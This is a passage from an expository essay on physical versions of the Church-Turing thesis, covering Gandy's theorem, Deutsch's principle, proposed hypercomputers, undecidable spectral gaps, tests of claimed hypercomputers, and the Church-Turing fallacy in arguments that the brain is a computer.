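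Gandy then proved that a Turing machine can compute any function that a device satisfying the four principles can compute. This is easy to see for the Game of Life. If only finitely many cells are on at the start, a Turing machine can write the pattern on its tape, go through the relevant cells one by one, check each cell's neighbours and write the next pattern on a fresh stretch of tape. It may need thousands of steps for one tick, but it gets the same patterns. The general proof is much harder, because a device may have any number of parts acting on the same region at once. Wilfried Sieg and John Byrnes later simplified the proof in *An abstract model for parallel computations* (1999).

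### Devices outside Gandy's theorem

The theorem applies only to machines that satisfy the principles. Gandy therefore needed a second premise, which he called Thesis P, that every discrete deterministic mechanical device satisfies them. Sieg finds Gandy's account of machines as general and convincing as Turing's account of clerks. Copeland and colleagues disagree, citing several kinds of device.

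Gandy left out analogue devices, in which smoothly varying quantities such as lengths or voltages stand for numbers. He returned to them in a 1993 manuscript, which Copeland and Shagrir (2007) quote at length in *Physical Computation*. Suppose we want to know which of the first *J* Turing machines halt. If we know an upper limit on how long the halting ones run, an ordinary computer can find out by running all *J* machines up to that limit, because any still running will never halt. Gandy claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine that answers all *J* questions correctly without already knowing such a limit. He presented this as a challenge to inventors, since he thought he could prove it only by severely restricting what counts as an analogue machine.

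Asynchronous devices have parts that don't share a clock. In an example from Copeland and Shagrir, two machines share a tape and each prints on the next free square, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. If their timing happens to put a 0 after the *i*th 1 exactly when the *i*th Turing machine halts on a blank tape, the shared tape records the solution to the halting problem, although each machine only repeats one digit. Gandy's descriptions of states don't allow for this sort of timing. The example needs a universe with an uncomputable pattern built into its laws, so it gives us no reason to expect such a device in ours. But nothing in the imagined universe is random or continuous, so Thesis P can't be true merely because of what "discrete" and "deterministic" mean.

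The relativistic devices are more troublesome, because Gandy wanted his principles to fit relativity. General relativity seems to allow arrangements in which one computer runs forever and its whole run lies within another's finite past. The second computer prints 0, asks the first to run some Turing machine, and changes the 0 to 1 if the first signals that the machine has halted. Once the whole run is in the second computer's past, the digit correctly shows whether the machine halts. Copeland and colleagues argue that such a pair is discrete and, in the usual physicist's sense, deterministic, since the starting state and the laws fix the result. Gandy's first principle is stricter and requires each state to follow from the one just before it. If the first computer never halts, it has no last step, so no state comes just before the pair's final state. Physicists disagree about whether such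 a pair could exist.

The theorem still covers a very large class of machines, including synchronous parallel computers of any size. It doesn't directly cover machines that make random choices, and it doesn't establish Thesis M.

### Wolfram and Deutsch

Gandy wrote about machines that calculate, but in 1985 two physicists independently proposed theses about all physical systems. Stephen Wolfram's "physical form of the Church-Turing hypothesis" was that universal computers "can simulate any physical system". In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, David Deutsch proposed that a "universal model computing machine operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system".

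Wolfram's statement doesn't specify how exact the simulation has to be, whereas Deutsch requires it to be perfect. But Deutsch allows the computer to be any universal machine that works by finite means, not just a Turing machine. A machine works by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it moves, the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be stated finitely.

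Deutsch presented his principle as a better-defined version of Turing's thesis. Turing had written about what would "naturally be regarded as computable", and Deutsch proposed to read this as whatever a real physical system can compute. He argued that a function can hardly count as "naturally" computable if it can't be computed in nature. But this is a play on the word "naturally", because Turing was asking what people would naturally count as calculation by a clerk. Deutsch's principle may well be more useful to physicists, but Turing's reasons for his own thesis don't support it.

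### Perfect and approximate simulation

A machine perfectly simulates a system, in Deutsch's sense, if some program makes it respond to every input exactly as the system does. If the system behaves randomly, the machine must produce each result with the same probability as the system does. A user who sees only the inputs and outputs can't tell the two apart.

A Turing machine can't do this for a pendulum that obeys classical physics. We can release the pendulum at any angle between, say, 0 and 1 radian. These angles are real numbers, and a diagonal argument like the one in the first section shows that nobody can list them all. The inputs to a Turing machine are finite strings of symbols, which we can list. So some angles correspond to no input, however much time and tape the machine has.

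Every real number has computable numbers as close to it as we like, so theorists usually require only simulation to any stated accuracy. Such simulation is possible even when small errors grow quickly. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1 doubles every second and loses its whole-number part. In binary, each doubling removes the first digit after the point, so to know the quantity to 10 binary places after 50 seconds, we need 60 places at the start. A Turing machine can compute in advance how many places it needs and then do the calculation.

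The same program has to approximate the system's state for every starting point, time and degree of accuracy. Otherwise the thesis would be trivially true, because for any single result there is a simple machine that prints it to three decimal places. Even in this weaker form, the thesis could be false. Mathematicians have described a wave that starts from computable conditions and later has values that no Turing machine can calculate, though nobody knows whether those conditions could occur in nature.

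Deutsch preferred to keep the requirement of perfect simulation and change the machine. His universal quantum computer has a finite processor and unlimited memory, like a Turing machine, but each bit is a two-state quantum system. A bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1 with weights cos *θ* and sin *θ*, and measuring it then gives 0 with probability cos²*θ*. Since *θ* can be any angle, the computer's possible inputs form a continuum. It can match a random process exactly even if no Turing machine can compute the probabilities. A Turing machine with a random number generator can approximate such a process as closely as we like, but can't match it exactly.

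According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deutsch did not prove that his computer can simulate every finite physical system, but he gave an argument for systems with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, those with a finite number of distinguishable states). He argued that because nothing can be cooled to absolute zero, no real system is perfectly isolated, so there is always some noise in how it changes. Any such noisy change is a weighted average of changes that the quantum computer can carry out exactly, so the computer can simulate it by choosing among those changes at random with the right probabilities. The method fails for an ideal, perfectly isolated system, which the computer can simulate as closely as desired but not exactly. Deutsch left open whether his argument covers all finite systems in nature, though he took some support from work on black holes, which suggests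 that a system inside a surface of finite area has only finitely many distinguishable states.

For functions of whole numbers, the universal quantum computer computes exactly the recursive functions. This is better evidence for Newell's conclusion than his list of equivalent formalisms, since Deutsch started from quantum physics rather than from a model of a human clerk. The evidence is only as good as the physical theory behind it, and Deutsch saw no logical reason why physics should be bound by Turing's limits.

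The quantum computer doesn't threaten the bold thesis either, because a clerk with enough time could calculate the probabilities of its results by multiplying matrices. But a machine that can calculate what a device will do can't always replace the device. Deutsch describes a program that produces two linked quantum bits, one after the other, so that the user can measure the first before the second arrives. A theorem of the physicist John Bell implies that no classical machine producing the outputs itself can reproduce the statistics of such measurements, even approximately. A Turing machine can still calculate those statistics, which is all the bold thesis requires.

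### Modest, bold and total theses

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini introduced the terms "modest" and "bold" in 2011, after many versions of the physical thesis had appeared. Copeland and Shagrir later added the total thesis. The total thesis entails the bold one, because anyone who can answer every question about a system can also calculate its successive states. The bold thesis entails the modest one, because physical computers are physical systems. Neither entailment holds in reverse. If the uncomputable wave could occur in nature, it would refute the bold thesis but not the modest one, because most people wouldn't say that a wave computes anything. The bold and modest theses are equivalent for anyone who thinks that every physical system is a computer.

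As the first section explained, the universal Turing machine is consistent with the bold thesis but not the total one, provided that we count a device with an endless tape as a physical system. Each of its steps is computable, but whether it ever halts is a question about all of them together. Whether the solar system is stable and whether some motion will repeat itself for ever are also questions with no time limit.

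The halting problem would be decidable if the tape were not endless. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no contact with the outside has at most 2ⁿ states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. A bigger computer can therefore always determine whether it halts. To find a more realistic counterexample to the total thesis, physicists have studied collections of quantum systems that have no largest member.

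In the 1930s, Church and Turing each defined an exact class of functions, so mathematicians could prove that the classes were the same. Piccinini finds that the bold theses of different authors, by contrast, are often "logically independent of one another". They differ about which systems they cover, how exact a simulation must be and which machine does the simulating, and no theorem removes these differences. In a world of continuous classical systems that Turing machines could approximate but not match, the bold thesis would be true, but a Turing machine could not provide the exact simulation that Deutsch's principle requires. If the laws of nature instead allowed a universal machine that worked by finite means and computed more than Turing's, Deutsch's principle could be true and the bold thesis would be false.

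### Did Church and Turing mean machines?

Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, has long argued that Church and Turing's thesis was only about human calculation. Shagrir's *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* describes this as the dominant account. Its main opponent is Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, who wrote that Turing discovered a universal machine "that could take over the work of any machine". Copeland objected that Hodges should have written "any Turing machine".

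In the lecture *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, Hodges (2002) defended his sentence with Church's 1937 review of Turing's paper. Church wrote that Turing counts a sequence as computable if one can devise a computing machine, of finite size and with parts of finite size, that writes it down. He added that Turing's further restrictions on the machine "obviously" cause no loss of generality, and mentioned the human calculator as a particular case. Church was supervising Turing's doctorate at the time, so Hodges doubts that Church wrote this carelessly.

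Copeland and Hodges also disagree about "oracles", which Turing introduced in a 1939 paper as imagined devices that supply answers no Turing machine can work out. In *Scientific American* in 1999, Copeland and Diane Proudfoot presented oracles as a forgotten idea of Turing's for building hypercomputers, for instance by measuring an electric charge with infinite precision. Hodges replied that Turing had said an oracle "cannot be a machine". In *Machines and Oracles*, he also called the proposal ludicrous as physics, because a charge consists of a whole number of elementary charges.

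Copeland's case rests on how Turing used his words. Turing explained in 1947 that by a "machine process" he meant one that the type of machine in his 1936 paper could carry out, so his remarks about what machines can do are mostly about Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Turing's paper does not contain Church's requirements of finite size. The logician Peter Smith reviewed a 2006 book in which both men had set out their positions, and judged in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years* (2007) that Copeland "seems clearly to get the best of this exchange".

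Copeland has the better case about Turing. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said his argument that a computer could imitate the brain works only if the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, and he mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington's view that quantum mechanics rules this out. He would hardly have needed this condition if he had thought his thesis covered every physical system. Hodges has a point about Church, whose review does seem to be about finite machines in general. But Church gave no argument for the step from finite machines to Turing machines beyond the word "obviously". Even if Turing and Church both believed a thesis about machines, their published arguments support only a thesis about clerks. Hodges agrees with Copeland that nobody should assume without investigation that the physical world is computable.

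### Which versions are empirical?

The bold thesis is an empirical hypothesis, because definitions can't settle what physical systems do. Gandy thought that his claim about discrete machines was nearly provable by reasoning alone. His theorem is mathematics, but his premise that real devices satisfy the principles depends on the speed of light limiting how fast signals travel and on parts having a minimum size, and it would be false in a Newtonian world.

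Whether the modest thesis is an empirical claim depends partly on what "computing" means. If it means following an effective method in the sense of the 1930s, the modest thesis follows from the original one, and a device that solved the halting problem would not count as computing. If it covers any physical process that reliably leads from an input to the right output, the modest thesis is a claim about nature that could be false. According to Copeland and colleagues, the pair of relativistic computers counts as computing on several current philosophical accounts, but not if computing means carrying out an algorithm in the classical sense.

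The total thesis is provably false for idealised machines with endless tapes, but for realistic systems it is another empirical hypothesis.

Deutsch took the empirical view furthest. He compared his principle to the conservation of energy, which physicists test only indirectly, through more specific theories. He also argued that people can do arithmetic only because the laws of physics "happen to" permit objects that behave like addition and multiplication. If they did not, he wrote, these operations would be uncomputable. Logicians can ignore this when they discuss what a clerk can do in principle, since they assume that the clerk can write, read and remember.

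If the physical theses are contingent, it is puzzling that they are so hard to refute. Dresner (2008) asks why a limit that Turing found by thinking about clerks should also be so hard to break with machines. Gandy's theorem suggests a partial answer. Clerks and ordinary machines both work in steps, and in each step only a limited amount of their surroundings can affect any one part. Turing derived this restriction from human perception and memory and Gandy derived it from the speed of light, but both proofs use it in much the same way.

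## What evidence bears on the physical versions, and could any observation refute them?

Nobody has observed a physical system that a Turing machine can't simulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, every computing machine that anyone has built computes only Turing-computable functions. The case against the physical theses therefore consists of proofs that no Turing machine can match certain hypothetical systems that physical theories seem to allow. Nearly all of these systems need something infinite, such as infinitely many steps, infinitely small parts or infinitely precise measurements.

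### Infinitely many steps in two minutes

An accelerating Turing machine has an ordinary table of rules, but it does each step in half the time of the previous one. If the first step takes a minute, the second takes half a minute and the third a quarter. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two minutes.

Such a machine could compute the halting function. To find out whether a given Turing machine halts, it prints 0 on a reserved square and then simulates that machine. If the simulated machine halts, the accelerating machine goes back and changes the 0 to 1. Otherwise the 0 stays, so after two minutes the square shows the right answer. If anyone could build this machine, it would refute the modest, bold and total theses, but not the original one.

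Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, doubts that the machine has an output. There is no last step, so the rules determine what is on the answer square at every moment before the two minutes are up, but not afterwards. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made the same point in 1962 about an imaginary lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely often in a finite time. To get an answer, we have to add a principle, for example that a square keeps its symbol until the machine changes it. Müller argues that with such a principle we could also compute impossible things, such as the highest natural number. But the principle applies only to squares that change finitely often. This includes the answer square, which changes at most once, but not a display that counts upwards forever. The halting machine therefore seems to be consistent.

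The serious objection is physical. During the hundredth step, light would travel less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton, so the machine's parts would have to keep shrinking. In 2001 E. B. Davies described a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which does the same, and so on. This seems compatible with Newton's mechanics, but Davies pointed out that it is impossible in a world made of atoms that obey quantum mechanics. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, rejects accelerating machines for the same reason ("Try and build that machine"). He takes this to support Deutsch's view that physics, rather than mathematics, determines what computers can do.

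### A computer outside a black hole

The previous section described a pair of computers that general relativity seems to allow, in which one computer's endless run lies within the other's finite past. István Németi and his collaborators in Budapest have worked out the most realistic version, which uses a large, slowly rotating black hole. An ordinary computer stays outside, simulating a Turing machine, and sends a signal if that machine halts. As a traveller who wants the answer falls into the hole, the computer runs faster and faster relative to the traveller's watch, with no upper limit. By a certain time on the watch, the computer's endless run is over, so if no signal has arrived, the simulated machine never halts.

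A black hole would normally tear the traveller apart, but Németi argues that the rotation would prevent this. He and his colleagues write that the design does not conflict with accepted scientific principles and that people might one day build it. Like the accelerating machine, it would refute all three physical theses.

It would also require a computer that never breaks down. If the chance of a breakdown in any year never falls below some fixed amount, however small, the computer will certainly break down eventually. The philosopher Tim Button has raised this objection, which applies to any machine that needs unlimited matter and time. The nearest suitable black hole is also probably too far away for us or our descendants to reach.

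Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that the obstacle is more fundamental. Their simplest case has no black hole. If a traveller accelerates steadily while a computer coasts, the two can meet again, and the traveller will have aged less than the computer. Borsten and Kim define the time advantage α as the computer's running time divided by the traveller's. In relativity alone, α can be as large as we like if the traveller accelerates hard enough. But quantum field theory predicts that empty space feels warm to anyone who accelerates, and that the temperature rises with the acceleration. If the traveller can survive temperatures up to *T* and the trip takes a time τ on the traveller's watch, then

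ln α ≤ π*T*τ

in units where the speed of light and the other constants of nature involved equal 1.

For a traveller who can survive 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this limit allows a factor of *e* to the power of 120 trillion for a one-second trip (the acceleration would be deadly, but the formula accounts only for heat). The factor is still finite, so the computer completes only finitely many steps before the two meet, and a traveller who has received no signal can't tell whether the simulated machine would have halted later.

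Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several other kinds of spacetime, including some where general relativity alone allows an infinite advantage. They conclude that quantum effects rule out hypercomputers of this type. They argue case by case, and parts of the argument depend on conjectures about quantum gravity, for which physicists have no accepted theory. They also assume that the traveller has a body. No time would pass for a traveller that was pure information sent as a light signal. In flat space, even such a traveller could not solve the halting problem, because the computer would have run for only a finite time when the signal returned.

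### A wave with an uncomputable height

In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published the uncomputable wave mentioned in the previous section. It obeys the wave equation, which describes how sound and other waves spread.

A simplified version shows how a computable start can lead to an uncomputable result. Suppose a wave starts from rest, is the same in every direction from a central point, and spreads at one metre per second. The wave equation implies that its height at the centre after one second equals the sum of its starting height and starting slope one metre out.

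We make the starting wave by adding up ripples, all of them about one metre from the centre. A clerk runs all the Turing machines side by side on blank tapes and lists the ones that halt, in the order they halt. If the *k*th machine on this list is machine number *m*, the *k*th ripple has zero height and a slope of 1/2ᵐ at exactly one metre, and its height is at most 1/2ᵏ everywhere. The starting height of the whole wave is then computable everywhere. For example, all the ripples after the twentieth together add less than a millionth to it.

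But the slope at one metre is the sum of 1/2ᵐ over every *m* for which the *m*th machine eventually halts. In binary, this number has a 1 in the *m*th place exactly when the *m*th machine halts. After one second, the height of the wave at the centre equals this number, and no Turing machine can calculate it to every accuracy we might ask for.

Such a wave would refute the bold and total theses but not the modest one. It would need infinitely many ripples, each thinner than the last. In this version the thirtieth ripple is only about a nanometre thick, and at that scale air behaves as separate molecules and no longer obeys the wave equation.

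The result also depends on what we mean by a good approximation. The later ripples can add noticeably to the height at the centre, but only in a region so small that they carry almost no energy. Pour-El and Richards later showed that if two waves count as close when their difference has little energy, then every wave with a computable start stays computable. In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that the heights are computable too if both the heights and the slopes of the starting wave are computable. Since a microphone responds to energy arriving over an area, it probably couldn't detect the uncomputable part of the wave.

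### Exact quantities and noise

There is a length between 0 and 1 metre whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th Turing machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who had a rod of exactly this length and could measure it perfectly could solve the halting problem. But reading even the 33rd digit would require measuring the rod to within about the width of an atom.

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann used the same idea in a theory of neural networks. These consist of simple units that multiply each signal they receive from one another by a number called a weight, then add up the results. In Siegelmann's networks, a weight can be any real number, including one with infinitely many digits. The previous section described a quantity that doubles every second and loses its whole-number part, which brings its binary digits to the front one by one. A few units can read the digits of a weight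 in a similar way. With the right weights, such a network can compute any function of strings of 0s and 1s, including the halting function. A physical network that did this would refute the modest thesis.

One problem is setting the weights. They would have to be uncomputable numbers, and *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that someone would already need a hypercomputer to build such a network. A natural object might happen to have an uncomputable length or voltage, and if such quantities really vary continuously, almost all their possible values are uncomputable. But we would not know which function the digits of that value represented.

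Noise is the other problem, because each doubling also doubles any error. An error of one millionth fills the whole range from 0 to 1 after 20 doublings. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce such networks to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can't check whether an arbitrarily long string contains as many 0s as 1s, which is easy for a Turing machine.

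Tien Kieu's proposal for a quantum hypercomputer also needs infinite precision, in this case to set up the system. The computer is meant to determine whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no Turing machine can do for all equations. Kieu wanted to design a quantum system for each equation whose lowest-energy state encodes the answer, and then let the system settle into that state. Critics object to the precision required. They also object that nobody would know when the system had settled, and that no Turing machine can solve the problem of finding this out.

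### Truly random sequences

Suppose we watch a radioactive sample and write down 1 for every second in which at least one atom decays and 0 for every other second. According to the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, the result is random. If this went on forever, the sequence would almost certainly be uncomputable, because there are only as many computable sequences as there are Turing machines, and they have total probability zero among all the possible sequences. (A real sample eventually runs out of atoms. From then on it gives only 0s, and a Turing machine can print that sequence.)

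Whether this refutes the bold thesis depends on what a simulation of a random process has to do. No Turing machine can predict the sequence from a description of the sample. But a Turing machine can calculate the probability of every possible finite sequence, and a machine that tosses coins can produce sequences with nearly the same probabilities. The total thesis is more vulnerable because it covers every question about the sample, including which digit comes next. Copeland and Shagrir therefore mention a version that uses probabilistic machines instead. Some physicists think that quantum mechanics isn't random because hidden facts determine when each atom decays.

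A radioactive sample doesn't refute the modest thesis because it doesn't compute a function. In *Computation in Physical Systems*, a process counts as computing only if people can use it to find the values of a function they specified in advance. They must be able to choose the input, read the output without error, and repeat the process with the same result. People can't use a radioactive sample to find out whether, for example, the 500th Turing machine halts.

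### Materials with undecidable properties

The best-known recent results concern the energy of materials. Quantum mechanics allows a material only certain energies. A material is "gapped" if there is a definite step between its lowest allowed energy and the next, and "gapless" if the allowed energies continue upwards from the lowest without a break. The step is called the spectral gap, and whether a material has one affects many of its properties.

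Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can take a description of how neighbouring atoms interact in a flat grid and always determine whether the material has a spectral gap. They showed how to choose the interactions, for any Turing machine, so that whether there is a gap depends on whether the machine halts. An algorithm that could always detect gaps would therefore solve the halting problem.

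The distinction between gapped and gapless materials strictly applies to infinite grids, but the proof has consequences for finite ones too. A grid can look gapless at every size up to some threshold and turn out to be gapped beyond it. The threshold can be as large as we like, and no Turing machine can calculate it from the interactions. Physicists computing the energies of larger and larger grids would never know whether the next one would show a gap.

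This threatens the total thesis but not the bold one. For a grid of any given size, the energies come from a finite table of numbers, so a Turing machine can calculate them to any accuracy. It can also simulate how the grid changes over time. The uncomputable question is about grids of all sizes at once, just as the halting question is about all of a Turing machine's steps.

Cubitt's group has since extended the result. In 2020 it proved the same for atoms in a single line. In 2021 it described a material whose behaviour depends on one adjustable number, and no algorithm can determine whether the material has a gap, even when that number is computable. In 2012 Jens Eisert and two colleagues had already shown that it is undecidable whether certain sequences of results can never occur when someone repeats a quantum measurement. The corresponding problem for classical measurements is decidable.

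All of these systems are theoretical, and Cubitt and his colleagues wrote in 2015 that it was "yet to be determined" whether the result holds for more natural models. The atoms in their proof need far more internal states than real atoms have in comparable models, and the problem may be decidable for realistic numbers of states. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that there is "not a shred of evidence" that the total thesis is false in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to call it true.

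### Could the universe be a simulation?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much stronger conclusion from undecidability, that the universe can't be a computer simulation. They assume that a final theory of physics would be a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a Turing machine could list. Gödel proved in 1931 that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues hold that some of these statements are physical facts, perhaps about the detailed states of black holes, and conclude that a complete theory needs a non-algorithmic part that makes them true. Since a simulation is algorithmic, it would leave this part out.

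A few weeks after the paper appeared, Redden (2025) replied in an online comment, *Provability vs. Execution*, that this confuses proving things about a system with running it. In Conway's Game of Life, discussed in the previous section, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but a computer can still work out each new pattern from the last. To show that the universe can't be simulated, one would have to find a physical process that needs the solution of an undecidable problem to reach its next state, and such a process would be a hypercomputer.

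Redden's objection seems decisive. Faizal and colleagues need the bold thesis to be false, but their examples, including the spectral gap, only count against the total thesis. They also don't show that any of Gödel's unprovable statements describes a black hole. Redden's reply is weak where he writes that nobody has shown hypercomputers to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis", because the physical thesis is what is in dispute. His main argument doesn't depend on this.

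The journal that published the original paper later printed a sympathetic letter, Khan (2026), *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*. Khan asked the physicists to make clear that the non-algorithmic part belongs to nature and not to human minds. They agreed in a reply published the same year, writing that nature itself contains truths that no algorithm can capture. They again cited the spectral gap and did not discuss the difference between proving and running. Undecidability hasn't ruled out that the universe is a simulation, but none of this is evidence that it is one.

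### Testing a claimed hypercomputer

Suppose someone claims that a sealed box produces uncomputable output. Any experiment on it will give a finite list of results, and a Turing machine can print any finite list. Deutsch concluded that no experiment could show directly that an output is uncomputable.

That may be too strict, since scientists don't usually expect certainty. Leshem (2018), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, sets a lower standard. After each new digit from the box, a procedure must either accept or reject the hypothesis that the box is printing a particular sequence. It may change its verdict any number of times, as long as it eventually settles on the right one. For a computable sequence such as the digits of π, we can meet this standard by calculating the digits ourselves, accepting the hypothesis as long as they match,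 and rejecting it for good at the first mismatch.

Leshem proved that no computable procedure meets even this standard if the sequence is uncomputable. Suppose one did for the sequence of answers to the halting problem. Given the true sequence, it would accept at every length from some point on, say from the thousandth digit. A Turing machine could then go through all strings of 0s and 1s with at least a thousand digits and cross out each one the procedure rejects, along with all its continuations. Only the true sequence would survive this forever, so every false beginning would die out after finitely many digits. The machine could therefore find the first *n* digits of the true sequence by waiting until all the surviving strings agreed on them, which would make the sequence computable and contradict the assumption that it isn't.

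The same standard can be met for some other hypotheses about uncomputable sets. Suppose a theory predicts that the average of some noisy measurements is a whole number, and that the Turing machine numbered by that average halts. We can keep measuring until our estimate settles on one whole number, while running the machine with that number and assuming that it never halts unless we see it halt. From some point on, our verdict will almost certainly be right.

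We could also test a box said to solve the halting problem. Whenever it prints "halts", we can require it to give the number of steps, then run the machine for that many steps to check. A "never halts" answer is wrong if the machine later halts. Confirming such an answer is harder, but mathematicians can sometimes prove that a machine runs forever.

Even a perfect score would not rule out that the box is an ordinary computer. Suppose it has answered correctly for the first million Turing machines. A short program could do the same if it contained the number of those machines that halt. It would run them all in parallel until that many had halted, then report that the rest never will. This would take far longer than anyone could wait, so a box that answered within minutes would be impressive. But we might still suspect that it contained a very good program for proving things about Turing machines.

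To go further than this, we would need a reason to believe that the box works, and only a physical theory could provide one. If a theory had passed many other tests, predicted that the box computes the halting function and explained how, and the box had never made a mistake, it would be reasonable to believe that the modest thesis was false. Scientists accept other general claims on finite evidence too. *Practical intractability* (2012), a critique of research on hypercomputers, similarly argues that anyone who proposes one has to explain what it would compute as precisely as Turing explained what his machines compute.

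The philosopher Konstantine Arkoudas rejects the idea of testing altogether. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports his argument that it is a category mistake to study what is computable as a branch of physics, because a process computes something only if its states represent something, and representation is not a physical concept. This is a fair point about the modest thesis, since we have to decide what the box's inputs and outputs stand for. But once we have decided, which output follows which input is a physical question. The argument doesn't affect the bold thesis, which doesn't involve representation.

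The same problem arises for evidence in favour of the theses. Every finite record is computable, so our records would be computable even if hypercomputers existed, and their computability is no evidence for the theses. We know ordinary computers compute only Turing-computable functions because we understand how they work, not because we have looked at their output. The physical theses are therefore better seen as consequences of physical theories than as generalisations from data, and we should believe them to the extent that we believe the theories.

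Borsten and Kim treat the physical thesis as a different claim for each physical theory, true for some and false for others. It seems to be false in classical general relativity, but it is true in ordinary quantum computing. Near a black hole, both general relativity and quantum theory matter, and physicists don't yet have an accepted theory that combines them.

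## Does the thesis show that the brain is a computer?

Computationalism is the view that people can see, remember and reason because their brains carry out computations. This is a stronger claim than saying a computer could simulate a brain, since meteorologists simulate storms on computers without supposing that storms compute anything. Philosophers and psychologists have often used the Church-Turing thesis to argue for computationalism.

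### The Church-Turing fallacy

Copeland (1998), in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, coined the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the belief that the thesis, or some theorem of Church's or Turing's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, uses the term for a bolder inference, which concludes that computationalism is true from the premises that the mind is a physical mechanism and that the thesis is true.

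One of Copeland's main examples is the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 1992 that it "follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate the brain, as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. Searle took the thesis to mean that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, but Church and Turing's thesis covers only steps that a clerk could carry out. Searle did not think that the brain is a computer, so he committed the fallacy only in Copeland's sense.

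Copeland's counterexample to Searle's version is a Turing machine with an oracle of the kind Turing imagined in 1939. It follows a finite program step by step, and one of its basic steps is to look up a value of the halting function. We can describe everything it does as a set of steps, yet no Turing machine can simulate it. Nobody knows whether physics allows an oracle, but the thesis doesn't rule out a brain that works this way.

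The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that, by Turing's results, a standard computer with the right program and enough time and memory "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". The halting function is a counterexample, since a simple rule fixes each of its values but no program can compute them all. The Churchlands had been more careful in 1983, when they assumed "with some safety" that what the mind-brain does is computable and concluded that a computer could in principle simulate it.

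The 1983 argument is valid. If the brain computes functions whose values a person could find by an effective method, then by the thesis a Turing machine can compute them too. Piccinini accepts this. But anyone who grants that the brain computes has already granted most of computationalism. The thesis adds only a limit on what the brain computes.

The premise about the brain is easy to leave out. Piccinini wrote in an encyclopedia entry that computers can perform any computation if Turing's thesis is correct, and that they can reproduce mental processes if a certain theory of the brain is also correct. He complained in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* that the condition about the brain was dropped after he submitted the text, so the entry was published under his name with the fallacy in it.

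Someone can believe that the mind is a physical mechanism and still deny that a Turing machine computes what the brain computes. The brain might compute something that no Turing machine can, or it might not compute at all, just as a stomach doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that nobody can calculate by an effective method.

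### Neurons as switches

The theory of the brain in Piccinini's entry dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts became the first to explain the mind using the modern mathematical notion of computation. In 1948 von Neumann described a simple version in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Each neuron either fires or doesn't, has a threshold of 1 or 2, and receives inputs that either excite or inhibit it. It fires after a fixed delay if the number of exciting inputs active at the same moment is at least its threshold and no inhibiting input is active.

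A neuron with threshold 2 and exciting inputs from A and B therefore fires only if A and B both fired. With threshold 1, it fires if either did. If A excites it and B inhibits it, it fires if A did and B didn't. Three neurons can detect that exactly one of A and B fired: one for "A but not B", one for "B but not A", and one with threshold 1 that both of these excite. A neuron that excites itself keeps firing once it has started, so it can serve as a memory. With enough such neurons, one can build a network for any table that gives an output for each combination of a fixed number of inputs.

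These networks are weaker than Turing machines. A network of ten neurons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible firing patterns, and that number never grows, so the network is only a finite automaton, like the noisy networks in the previous section. To match a Turing machine, it needs a tape and a way to read and write on it. Piccinini (2004) complains that many writers nevertheless credit McCulloch and Pitts with proving that the networks can compute whatever Turing machines can.

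McCulloch and Pitts offered their theory as a "psychological justification" of the Church-Turing thesis. If all thinking consists of neurons firing in the kind of network they described, then people can calculate only what a Turing machine can. This argument infers the thesis from a claim about the brain, so it doesn't commit the fallacy, but it depends on their theory of the brain, which Piccinini thinks was implausible even in 1943. The thesis doesn't depend on their argument, because Turing's own argument for it makes no assumptions about neurons.

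Von Neumann, by contrast, took McCulloch and Pitts to have proved that a suitable finite network can do "anything that can be completely and unambiguously put into words". He thought this ended attempts to name some activity of the nervous system that no mechanism could perform.

Taken literally, his claim is false. "Fire if the string contains as many 0s as 1s" is a complete and unambiguous instruction, but no finite network can follow it for strings of every length. A network with a tape can, but even that network can't compute the halting function, which also has an unambiguous definition. The claim is true of any behaviour that a finite table can describe.

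Piccinini calls this passage perhaps the earliest example of the Church-Turing fallacy, because he reads it as an argument that the brain computes. Von Neumann is more cautious in the rest of the lecture. He knew that the nervous system also depends on the chemistry of the blood, which varies smoothly, and he told his audience that for simplicity he would treat organisms "as if they were purely digital automata". He also questioned whether the network would fit inside the organism and whether all behaviour could be put into words.

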